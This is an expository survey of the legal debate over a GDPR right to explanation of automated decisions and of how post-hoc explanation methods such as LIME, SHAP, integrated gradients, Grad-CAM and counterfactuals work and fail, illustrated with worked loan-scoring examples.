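They repeatedly generated artificial datasets of 500 people, varying the proportions who were white and non-white. Everyone had a 95% probability of repaying a loan. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimated each person's probability of repayment along with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. A cautious lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the interval was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population.

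A short calculation shows where the 30% comes from. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for a probability of 95% and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the 90% threshold. If 95% of a group of n people have repaid, the standard error of the estimate is 1/√(0.95 × 0.05 × n). The lower end of the interval is therefore

2.94 − 1.96/√(0.0475n).

This exceeds 2.20 only when n is at least 145, or 29% of 500. Converting the results back into probabilities gives these lower bounds:

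| Non-white people among the 500 | Lower bound, non-white | Lower bound, white | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 84.2% | 92.6% | White applicants only |
| 100 (20%) | 88.5% | 92.4% | White applicants only |
| 150 (30%) | 90.1% | 92.2% | Everyone |
| 250 (50%) | 91.5% | 91.5% | Everyone |

The effect can also reinforce itself. A lender that refuses loans to a group never learns whether the group's members would have repaid, so it gains new repayment data only about everyone else.

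Goodman and Flaxman presented uncertainty bias as a problem that deleting variables does not address. In their simulation, deleting race would address it, because the model's predictions can be less certain for non-white applicants only if race is an input. Removing the bias is harder with real credit files. As Goodman and Flaxman noted, a practical model uses combinations of occupation, location and spending habits, and the rare combinations have few past cases. If members of a minority more often have unusual files, the bias can return even without a race variable.

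They took this as a reason to demand explanations people can understand, but the simulation also shows how an explanation can leave out the reason for a refusal. The model predicts about 95% for both groups, so a feature attribution for that prediction would correctly show that race makes almost no difference. A refused applicant would need to know about the lower bound and the rule that uses it. The model is already about as interpretable as models get, and the unfairness comes from the lender's decision rule and the shortage of data.

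### The case against a right

In January 2017, another Oxford group, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, posted a rebuttal titled *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that the GDPR creates only a limited "right to be informed".

Wachter and colleagues distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision. A credit-scoring company might explain its system by listing the types of data it considers and describing how lenders use the scores. To explain a specific decision, it would tell an applicant her score, the data it used in her case, and the weight it gave them. Before a decision, the company can only explain the system. People had been claiming a right to have a specific decision explained afterwards, so Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in the GDPR.

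Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) found no right to explanation among the safeguards listed in Article 22 of the GDPR, and they thought the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no such right. The European Parliament then proposed adding one to the article itself, where it would have been binding. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in the preamble instead, and the final text has it there.

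The Parliament's draft also raises doubt about which decision the explanation in Recital 71 concerns. The draft called for "human assessment" and for an explanation of the decision reached after "such assessment", which seems to mean the human reviewer's decision. The final recital refers to "human intervention" instead but keeps the phrase "such assessment", so it is no longer clear which assessment is meant. Goodman and Flaxman inserted "algorithmic" when quoting the final text in the first version of their paper, while Selbst and Powles inserted "human" when quoting the Parliament's proposal. Even if Recital 71 were binding, a company might therefore argue that it owed an explanation only after a person had reviewed the case.

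Wachter and colleagues rejected Articles 13 and 14 as a basis for a right to have a decision explained because of timing. A company must give the notice when it collects the data, or soon afterwards if the data come from a third party, and it has usually made no decision by then. Article 15 was harder to reject, since people can request access at any time, including after a refusal. Here they relied on the wording, which is the same as in Articles 13 and 14. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version refers to the effects the company intends. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter and turned to national practice under the 1995 directive, which had also granted access to the "logic involved".

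That practice had mostly favoured companies. French and British rules let people learn which factors counted but not their exact weights. German law had gone further than the directive by letting people ask for the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision. It granted this right separately from access to the "logical structure" of the processing, and Wachter and colleagues took this as a sign that the two were different. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA, a credit bureau, to keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights and comparison groups. Austria was less consistent. Its data protection commission once stated that access could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

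In the SCHUFA case, the German court found no automated decision because the bureau only supplied a score and a person made the final decision. If a human signature is enough to avoid Article 22, a lender can escape the related duties by having an employee approve each of its algorithm's results. The Parliament had wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text omitted "or predominantly".

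Despite their paper's title, Wachter and colleagues did not rule out a future right to explanation. A court might decide, for example, that people cannot contest a decision they don't understand. They noted, however, that under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, a person could demand a new decision without learning what was wrong with the old one.

### "Meaningful" to whom?

Selbst and Powles thought that both Oxford papers had neglected the most important words in the GDPR. The 1995 directive had required "knowledge of the logic involved", whereas Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require *meaningful* information about it. Selbst and Powles argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training, and should be judged by what it enables her to do. It should at least let her exercise her rights, for example by working out whether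 she has a discrimination case. They were content to call this a right to explanation but cared more about its substance than its name.

The test allows different methods of explanation. Requiring companies to always list the main factors might exclude neural networks for which another kind of explanation would be useful. Selbst and Powles found support for this flexibility in the translations, since the French and Dutch versions refer to "useful" information and the German word is closer to "informative". But they also argued that companies may not use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires.

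They also criticized the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Anyone with a complete explanation of the model and the applicant's data can therefore work out her result. A company can even work it out before it formally decides, which undermines the argument about timing.

This is correct for the two-feature apartment model in the Microsoft experiments, where the formula and the square footage give the price. It is much less helpful for a deep network. A complete description of the network is the list of its weights, and running an applicant's data through them gives her score but doesn't show why it is low. In practice, companies would offer a partial explanation, such as the average importance of each feature. But missed payments can matter little on average and still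 decide one person's case. Selbst and Powles conceded that an average explains a good deal about a typical applicant's result but nothing about an unusual applicant's. The distinction therefore still holds for partial explanations. It disappears only for complete ones, which nobody can give in an understandable form for a deep network.

Selbst and Powles's argument from purpose is stronger. Article 22 gives people a right to contest certain decisions, and Article 12 requires companies to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. A loan applicant who learns only that the lender considers income, address and payment history can't tell which of them to dispute. Selbst and Powles also pointed out that Wachter and colleagues used recitals selectively. Wachter and colleagues had set Recital 71 aside as non-binding, yet relied on Recitals 47 and 63 to argue that trade secrets could greatly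 limit what companies disclose.

Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. They observed that people often cannot understand the algorithms used to judge them, and that with machine learning the company may not understand them either. Publishing the code would not help in such cases. They proposed "legibility", which combines transparency with comprehensibility, and read Articles 13 to 15 and 22 together as requiring it. On their reading, people should be able to understand both how a system is built and how the company uses it in practice. They also argued that Article 22 should still apply when a human has only a nominal role in the decision.

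The idea of legibility draws attention to the possibility that a company may not understand its own system, which the other authors mostly treated as a technical matter. A lender that bought a deep network and does not know why the network rejects applicants has no secret to disclose, and would have to find out the reasons before it could comply.

### Whether explanations are the right remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) focused less on whether the right existed than on how much good it would do. They considered the conditions for triggering it restrictive and unclear, and doubted that the explanations computer scientists were developing would match the legal idea of "meaningful information about the logic of processing".

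Edwards and Veale's larger objection, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), was that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. A rejected applicant has to realise that a machine was involved, request information, understand the reply, and then bring a complaint. If a model treats a whole group unfairly, a single explanation may not reveal it, since the applicant cannot see how other people fared. With Goodman and Flaxman's simulated lender, for example, the evidence of unfairness is the pattern of refusals, which an auditor could find quickly but an applicant might never see.

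Edwards and Veale preferred to build on other parts of the GDPR, such as privacy by design, voluntary certification schemes and seals, and the impact assessments that a company must carry out before risky processing. These measures put the burden on companies and regulators, who can examine the system as a whole. They do not help an individual who wants to know why she was refused, and Edwards and Veale did not propose to abolish individual rights.

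They also showed that lawmakers could write a clearer right. French administrative law covers public decisions that an algorithm only assists, so the duty to explain applies even when a human makes the final decision. On request, the authority must disclose how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, the parameters it applied to that person and, where appropriate, their weights. This explains a specific decision after it is made, which Wachter and colleagues could not find a right to in the GDPR. But the French law applies only to public administration, and a list of weights is far more informative for a formula that allocates benefits than for a deep network.

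### The authorities' guidelines and the position in 2018

The EU's national data protection authorities, which would enforce the GDPR, issued joint advice through the Article 29 Working Party. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* appeared in draft in October 2017 and in final form in February 2018.

The authorities said that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. This closes much of the loophole that worried Wachter and colleagues, at least for companies whose employees approve whatever the computer recommends. It is less clear how the requirement applies when one company produces a score and another makes the decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

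On explanation, the authorities partly supported each side. As Selbst and Powles reported, the draft treated Article 15 as a means of overseeing automated decisions in general, not as a right to have one's own decision explained. Yet it also stated that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". The Article 29 Working Party kept this tension in the final version. Companies need not disclose the full algorithm, but they should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. The authorities added that complexity does not excuse a company from providing this information.

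The guidelines also recommended testing algorithms to show that they work as intended and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats this recommendation as a matter for designers, programmers and certifiers, while the GDPR's rights to information serve individuals. Testing is the part of the guidelines most likely to catch uncertainty bias.

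When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, a lender using a deep network for fully automated decisions clearly had to tell applicants that it used such a system, give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences, and let them ask for human review. It was unclear whether a rejected applicant could insist on the reasons for her own refusal. The guidelines, which were advisory, suggested that she should be able to understand those reasons. The Court of Justice did not begin to interpret the new provisions until 2023, and the Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22.

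Besides the legal uncertainty, companies faced a less obvious technical one. Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a test for whether an explanation accurately reflected how a model reached its decision. A lender could easily list its network's inputs, but it would need a post-hoc method to say which of them had led to a particular refusal. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed counterfactual explanations for this purpose in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), while maintaining that no binding right to explanation existed.

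## How the standard explanation methods work, 2016–2018

Five methods published in 2016 and 2017 became standard ways to explain the output of an opaque model: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations. A small loan formula makes it possible to check most of them by hand. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.4 × income − 0.8 × debt + 20,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and requires a score of 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 16 − 12 + 20 = 24, so the lender refuses her. This formula is an interpretable model, and nobody would need a post-hoc method to understand it. That makes it a useful test case, because if two exact methods give different answers here, they must be answering different questions.

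### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", estimates how a model's output responds to changes close to one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that will accept inputs and return outputs, so the user does not need to see the weights. The procedure has four steps:

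1. Make a few thousand variations of the input. For a text, delete random words. For a photograph, grey out random patches.
2. Run each variation through the model and record the output.
3. Give each variation z a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D measures the distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a small number of features, such as ten.

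LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f is the original model and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For the refused applicant, LIME could try incomes and debts slightly above and below hers. Because the loan formula is linear, the fitted model would recover its coefficients. Each extra thousand euros of income adds 0.4 points, and each extra thousand of debt subtracts 0.8. These coefficients are correct, but they are the same for every applicant, including those the lender approved. She could use them to work out how a change in income or debt would affect her score, but they don't explain why it was low.

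With a deep network, the coefficients also depend on the width of the region around the applicant that LIME uses. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* includes a one-variable curve for which the fitted line slopes up or down depending on this width. A lender's network might similarly give higher scores as income rises from 38 to 42, even though scores fall overall between 20 and 60. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models are so nonlinear that no linear model is faithful even nearby, and suggest showing users how well the linear model fits. The choice of patches or words also limits what LIME can explain. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches one by one cannot reveal that the tint is the reason.

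LIME has been most persuasive at catching models that are right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the model classified only 57.3% correctly.

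In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. People can recognise that kind of fault at a glance, but they would find it harder to notice that a credit model puts slightly too much weight on income.

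### SHAP: dividing a score among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) instead measures how much each feature contributed to the gap between this score and a reference score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the original problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees and has to divide the total fairly among them.

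Shapley's answer is to let the employees arrive one at a time, record how much the profit changes with each arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. Let F be the set of all features, and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

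φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that assign each feature a number, its contribution, and add the contributions to a starting value. They show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The starting value and the contributions must add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must contribute nothing. If the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination of features, its contribution must not fall.

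This proof applies once someone has defined v, but a loan model has no setting for "income unknown". The software must substitute other incomes, usually those of real applicants. For a linear formula with independent features, each feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and scores 32. The refused applicant's income contributes 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4 and her debt contributes −0.8 × (15 − 10) = −4. Together they account for the whole difference between the average score of 32 and her score of 24, and income and debt appear equally responsible.

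### One refusal, several correct explanations

The lender could just as well compare her with the people it approves. If their average income is 60 and average debt is 10, they score 36, and income now counts for twice as much as debt. One method in the American credit commentary compares applicants with people who only just passed. If those people's average income is 45 and average debt is 10, debt becomes the main reason.

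| Comparison | Income, debt | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50, 10 | 32 | −4 | −4 |
| Average approved applicant | 60, 10 | 36 | −8 | −4 |
| Average applicant who only just passed | 45, 10 | 30 | −2 | −4 |
| No income and no debt | 0, 0 | 20 | +16 | −12 |

Every row is correct, and in each the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score of 24 and the comparison score. A single decision therefore has several correct explanations, which differ because they compare the applicant with different people. The last row makes her income look like an advantage because it compares her with someone who has no income.

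The meaning of a zero reference can depend on how a programmer coded the data, even though zero seems neutral. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts lower values for men. With an all-zero reference, a man's sex contributes 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if women are coded as 0, although the model makes the same predictions either way.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates the choice of comparison to a finding from the social sciences that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. A refused applicant presumably wants to know why the lender refused her when it approved others, so comparing her with all applicants, many of whom it also refused, does not quite answer her question.

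Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found that the choice of comparison group matters with real loan data. They trained a model on five features to predict defaults among borrowers at Lending Club, an American loan company, and examined a high-income applicant whom the model rejected with a risk score of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applications, which had an average score of 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the applicant with accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, those features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. But a lender that used the first comparison would have told the applicant that three of the five features contributed nothing.

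### Counterfactual explanations and their legal purpose

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, instead of dividing up the score. The refused applicant is 6 points short. She would have passed with €15,000 more income a year (0.4 × 15 = 6) or €7,500 less debt (0.8 × 7.5 = 6).

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find such changes with almost the same mathematics that trains a network. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data x until it finds a nearby x′ with the desired score y′. It solves

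min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant. The program raises λ until x′ comes close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can produce different counterfactuals.

The distance d determines which counterfactual counts as closest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies, and adding up the results. If typical variations are 10 for income and 4 for debt, raising income by 15 is a distance of 1.5 and cutting debt by 7.5 is a distance of about 1.9, so raising income is the closer change. If debts typically vary by 6, the second distance falls to 1.25 and cutting debt is closer. Adding up squared changes instead, without adjusting for typical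 variation, makes the closest change a combination of 3 more income and 6 less debt. The suggested measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

The same search can expose discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small network on data about American law students to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their first counterfactuals included race values of 0.3 and −0.3, although the dataset uses only 0 and 1. They then restricted race to those two values. In the resulting counterfactual for one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted average grades if the student had both scored 33.5 and been white, which showed that the network was using race. However, a counterfactual that changes only income does not show that race was irrelevant.

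Their motive was partly legal. They expected companies to resist a binding right to explanation, because explaining a network's internal logic was very difficult and might reveal trade secrets. A law requiring companies to explain that logic to lay people could also rule out many standard models. A counterfactual avoids these difficulties and still helps an applicant understand the decision, contest it if the lender has recorded her income wrongly, or work out what to change before she applies again. They proposed that companies provide counterfactuals on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even where a human had been involved. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice similarly suggested that a company might tell people how different data would have changed the result.

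A counterfactual is reliable advice only if its assumptions hold. The method treats features as independent, but someone who changes jobs to earn €15,000 more may then have a short employment history, which might count against her in a real credit model. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. They also accept that counterfactuals do not explain how a system works as a whole and cannot provide the statistical evidence needed to assess racial bias.

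For images, the search often finds a change that alters the network's answer but is too small for a person to see. Researchers call images changed in this way adversarial examples. They are a serious safety problem and make poor explanations.

### What a network with interactions adds

In the loan formula, an extra thousand euros of income is worth 0.4 points whatever the applicant owes. Deep networks usually lack this property. Suppose another lender uses a network with its own scale and a pass mark of 40. For one applicant, the network gives these average scores as the software reveals more of her data:

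| What is known | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debt only | 35 |
| Income and debt | 30 |

If income comes first, it adds 10 points, and debt then subtracts 30. If debt comes first, it subtracts 15, and income then subtracts 5. Averaging over the two orders gives +2.5 for income and −22.5 for debt, which sum to −20, the change from 50 to 30.

Her income raises the score on its own but slightly lowers it when combined with her debts, perhaps because past borrowers with this combination often defaulted. The figure of +2.5 doesn't show this, since income doesn't add 2.5 points in either order. The separate effects, +10 for income and −15 for debts, would bring the score to 45. The remaining −15 comes from their combination, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each feature. This convention is reasonable, but an applicant who reads "+2.5" might conclude that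 her income helped her, when it actually lowered her score given her debts.

Like interactions, correlations between features in real data complicate explanations. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a removal company's hiring model that recommends every man and no women. In their example data, everyone who is good at lifting is also male. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to explain.

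Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which gives conditional Shapley values, fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. Lifting well then implies being male, so sex and lifting each receive 0.05, even though the model does not use lifting. Marginal Shapley values are calculated by filling in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and they give 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting.

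An auditor who wants to know what the model uses needs the marginal version. The conditional version can give credit to a variable that isn't an input to the model, which is sometimes useful. If a lender has deleted ethnic origin but kept postcodes, for example, the conditional version could help show that the scores still carry information about ethnicity. A weakness of the marginal version is that it tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with an enormous mortgage. Chen and colleagues recommend the conditional version for understanding the information a prediction carries, and the marginal version for understanding the function the model computes.

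### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also explain the gap between an input and a reference, but they do so by adding up the network's gradients along a path between the two. Gradients are the rates at which the network's output changes with each input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It requires access to the gradients, so an outsider who can only submit applications cannot use it.

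The gradient at the applicant's own data can be misleading. If a network's score rises with income up to 60 and then levels off, the gradient at an income of 80 is zero, although the applicant would score much worse without that income. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore follow a straight line from a reference x′, which they call the baseline, to the actual input x, and add up the gradients along the way:

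IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move together from their baseline values to their actual values. The contributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual and baseline values. The linear loan formula has a constant gradient, so the method gives the same contributions as Shapley values, which are −4 and −4 when the baseline is the average applicant, and +16 and −12 when it is zero.

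Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. Suppose a lender will lend the smaller of two limits, which for one customer are €100,000 based on income and €300,000 based on the value of her house. The baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to these values. The income limit is always the smaller along that line, so only changes in income affect the loan, and income is credited with the full €100,000. Shapley values raise one limit at a time and average over both orders. The loan stays at zero until the second limit rises, so each limit is credited with €100,000 in one order and nothing in the other, an average of €50,000. Both answers are defensible, since income is the limit that currently binds, but she would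 get no loan if either limit were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends an entirely black image as the baseline for photographs, because it contains no objects. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that is black in the photograph receives a contribution of zero. This could matter for the runway camera at dusk, when a dark strip between rows of lights may be important evidence.

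Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by first listing properties that an attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that separated faults in the explanation from faults in the network. They also argued that the method was uniquely suitable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such proofs are a reason to use integrated gradients only for someone who wants the properties they assume.

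Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether molecules will be active against a biological target. The method assigned identical contributions to several atoms in one molecule, although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to discover that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them.

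### Grad-CAM heat maps

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that raised the score for a particular answer, such as "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly a pattern appears at each location in the image. Early layers respond to simple patterns and later ones to patterns closer to parts of objects, so Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer.

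The program runs the image through the network and calculates how much the score yᶜ for answer c would change with each number in feature map Aᵏ. It averages these gradients over the map's Z cells to give the map a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜAᵏ).

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. In a cell where their values are 4 and 2, the total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the heat map colors the cell. Where the values are 1 and 6, the total is −1, and the cell stays blank. The program then enlarges the grid to cover the photograph.

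This method requires access to the network's internals but no retraining. The gradients are computed for one answer at a time, so a picture of a cat and a dog produces separate maps for "cat" and "dog". The loan example has no equivalent of these maps, because a table of income and debt has no regions to highlight.

The maps are coarse, only 14 × 14 cells for two well-known image networks of the period. A warm area over the runway would show that the network responded to roughly the right place, but not whether it relied on the painted markings, the edge of the tarmac or the lights. Selvaraju and colleagues partly address this by multiplying the heat map by the output of a finer, pixel-level method. In one example, the combined map picks out the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat. Even a convincing picture may not reflect what the network has learned, and researchers began to test this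 systematically in 2018.

### Computing cost and current practice

Grad-CAM needs the least computation of the five, because it runs the network forward once and partly backward once. Integrated gradients replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which Sundararajan and colleagues found was usually accurate to within 5%. Users can check whether the contributions add up to the difference in output. LIME used 5,000 variations to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees, which took under 3 seconds on a 2016 laptop. It took about 10 minutes to explain a large network's prediction for one image.

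Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of features, which means 4 subsets for two features, about a million for 20 and more than a billion for 30. Most software therefore takes a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a linear model in much the same way as LIME but gives a subset of s out of M features the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights the regression returns Shapley values, whereas LIME's own weights generally do not.

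For models made of decision trees, one algorithm calculates exact marginal Shapley values with respect to a chosen set of reference cases. No equivalent algorithm works for all deep networks. Deep SHAP passes contributions backward through the network, layer by layer, treating each non-linear part as if it were linear. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison of 24 algorithms, Deep SHAP always gives the same answer for the same reference cases, but the answer is biased.

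Sampling introduces a different error, and explanations seldom include an estimate of it. Merrick and Taly measured it using a model of hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to +15 rentals, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. The average was still misleading because the hour's positive and negative effects mostly cancelled, even though it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. A lender that ranked its reasons using only 100 reference cases could send different letters to two identical applicants.

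Conditional values are even harder to calculate, because the software has to estimate which incomes are plausible for someone with this applicant's debt, and few past applicants may match her closely. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the conditional version highly sensitive to sparse data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but, to make the calculation practical, suggested assuming that features are independent, which produces marginal values. Two programs can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the removal company's hiring model.

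Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025 and 2026. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in missing features: at random, conditionally on the known ones, or according to a model of cause and effect. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in Shapley-based explanation and estimates it with networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. These papers show that researchers still use Shapley values, but they are weaker evidence of what lenders use. A lender that uses them would need to record the version, the comparison group and the number of samples so that others could check its reasons.

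## Whether explanations match the model, and the case for interpretable models, 2018 onward

Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known correct explanation of a deep network's output to compare against. If a heat map highlights the runway lights, researchers have no reference showing whether the network relied on them. From 2018, they tested faithfulness indirectly by damaging networks to see whether the explanations changed, comparing explanation methods with one another, and proving theorems about what an explanation can reveal. The results were mostly unfavourable to post-hoc methods and strengthened the case for models that need no separate explanation.

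### Heat maps of damaged networks

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several popular kinds of heat map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one of their networks, Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, they randomised the weights block by block from the output back towards the input and redrew the heat maps after each step.

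Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps made from plain gradients and those from Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that had seemed to pick out a tiger cat's stripes, takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation and also failed the test. The stripes therefore probably came more from the photograph than from anything the network had learned about cats. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a network or training data, gives strikingly similar results.

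Integrated gradients had a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several of the network's blocks had been randomized. But the signs of the contributions were scrambled, so the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. With a black baseline, black pixels always get a contribution of zero, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradients are noise.

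Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones, because the labels had no connection to the images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the integrated-gradients map for that of a working network.

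Failing these tests can disqualify a method, but passing them, as Grad-CAM did, shows only that its maps depend on the weights, not that they describe the network's reasoning correctly. The failures also affect fewer methods than people sometimes suggest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Researchers still use the test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier.

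### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the explanations may conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 said they had often found contradictions between explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy listed as a factor for a loan denial in one explanation and as a factor against the denial in another.

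The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on these. If one method's top three features are debt, income and missed payments, and another's are debt, missed payments and age, they share two of three, giving a feature agreement of 0.67. Only debt is in the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is 0.33.

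The researchers compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. One dataset concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and had only seven features. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. Results on photographs depended on the size of the image regions being scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which scored single pixels.

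Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the loan formula, the gradients are 0.4 for income and −0.8 for debt, which makes debt look more important. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, this gives +16 and −12, which makes income look more important. Both results are exact. In the COMPAS experiments, these two methods disagreed strongly on every model the researchers applied them to, including a simple logistic regression, while the multiplied version agreed well with integrated gradients. The conflict therefore arises at least partly because the methods measure different things.

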